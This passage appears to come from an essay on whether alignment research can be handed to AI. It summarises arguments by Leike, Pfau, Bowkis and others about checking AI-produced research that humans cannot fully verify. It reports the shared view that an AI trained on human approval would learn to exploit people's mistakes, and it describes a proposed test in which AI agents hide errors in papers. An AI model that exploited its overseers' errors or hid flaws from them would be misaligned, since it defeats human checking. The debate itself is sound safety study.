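The weak model stands in for a human who supervises a more capable AI. Suppose it gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model gets 75% after learning from it but would get 90% after learning from correct answers. The strong model has then recovered half of the gap. One reader of Leike's post objected that the fraction of the gap recovered does not capture the hard part of the problem. Researchers can calculate it only for questions whose answers they already know, so they have to assume that a method that works on those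 questions will also work on ones nobody can answer.

For the parts of research that depend on taste, Leike suggests replacing judgment with effort. AI could try many ideas, including some that a person with good taste would have skipped, and repeat the most interesting experiments many times. He adds that decisions requiring taste take up only a small fraction of his team's time. That fraction may understate their importance, since a scientist can choose a problem in an afternoon and then spend two years on it.

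Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, raised three objections in the comments. He argued that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, and that this correction would stop if closely related models did all the work. He also said that fuzzy judgments run through all of research, so nobody can check them separately. Finally, he feared that AI would lose touch with human standards as it surpassed human abilities.

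Leike agreed that shared errors are a worry, but expected a period in which people still check the important results and can adjust their instructions to the AI when they find a pattern of mistakes. He thought most of the small judgments don't matter much. On the third point, he said that an AI only needs to match human researchers, so developers can train it on examples from those researchers and leave further progress to the AI.

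Pfau was not satisfied, arguing that an AI that reads and produces many papers' worth of research in a week will develop its own sense of what is worth pursuing, as experienced scientists do, and may be just as unable to explain it. People would then have to either follow judgments they can't check or give up much of the speed that made the AI useful.

Leike's first answer works only while people can read the important results, and in some fields that period may be short. Mathematicians already can't keep up with what AI produces, though they can have a computer check the proofs. Alignment researchers have no similar way to check whether an experiment was relevant.

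### Where the parties divide

Nobody in this dispute thinks judging is always easier or always harder than doing. Wentworth and Christiano disagree about how often people miss serious flaws and how much it helps when someone points one out. Carlsmith and the UK researchers don't need to settle that, because they consider only one field.

Within that field, all of them except perhaps Wentworth expect AI to do the measurable work well and people to be able to check it. Even Wentworth thinks there is a significant chance that people will successfully hand most alignment work to AI, though he doesn't expect this approach to work in general. They disagree about the rest. Leike thinks measurable work and brute effort can get developers most of the way to a trustworthy AI researcher. Carlsmith agrees, but with less confidence. Bowkis and colleagues think judgments people can't check are part of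 almost every step, including the final decision about whether the AI is safe.

Leike and his critics agree that an AI trained on people's approval will eventually learn to exploit their mistakes, and that nobody can test a superintelligence's safety by releasing it. His plan therefore depends on developers building a trustworthy AI researcher before either problem becomes serious. He expects AI to improve gradually enough for people to notice problems and adjust. Bowkis and colleagues fear that the research will look equally convincing whether or not the plan has worked. They suggest measuring the danger by having AI agents hide errors in a collection of papers and counting how many of the errors people can find with the help of other AI.
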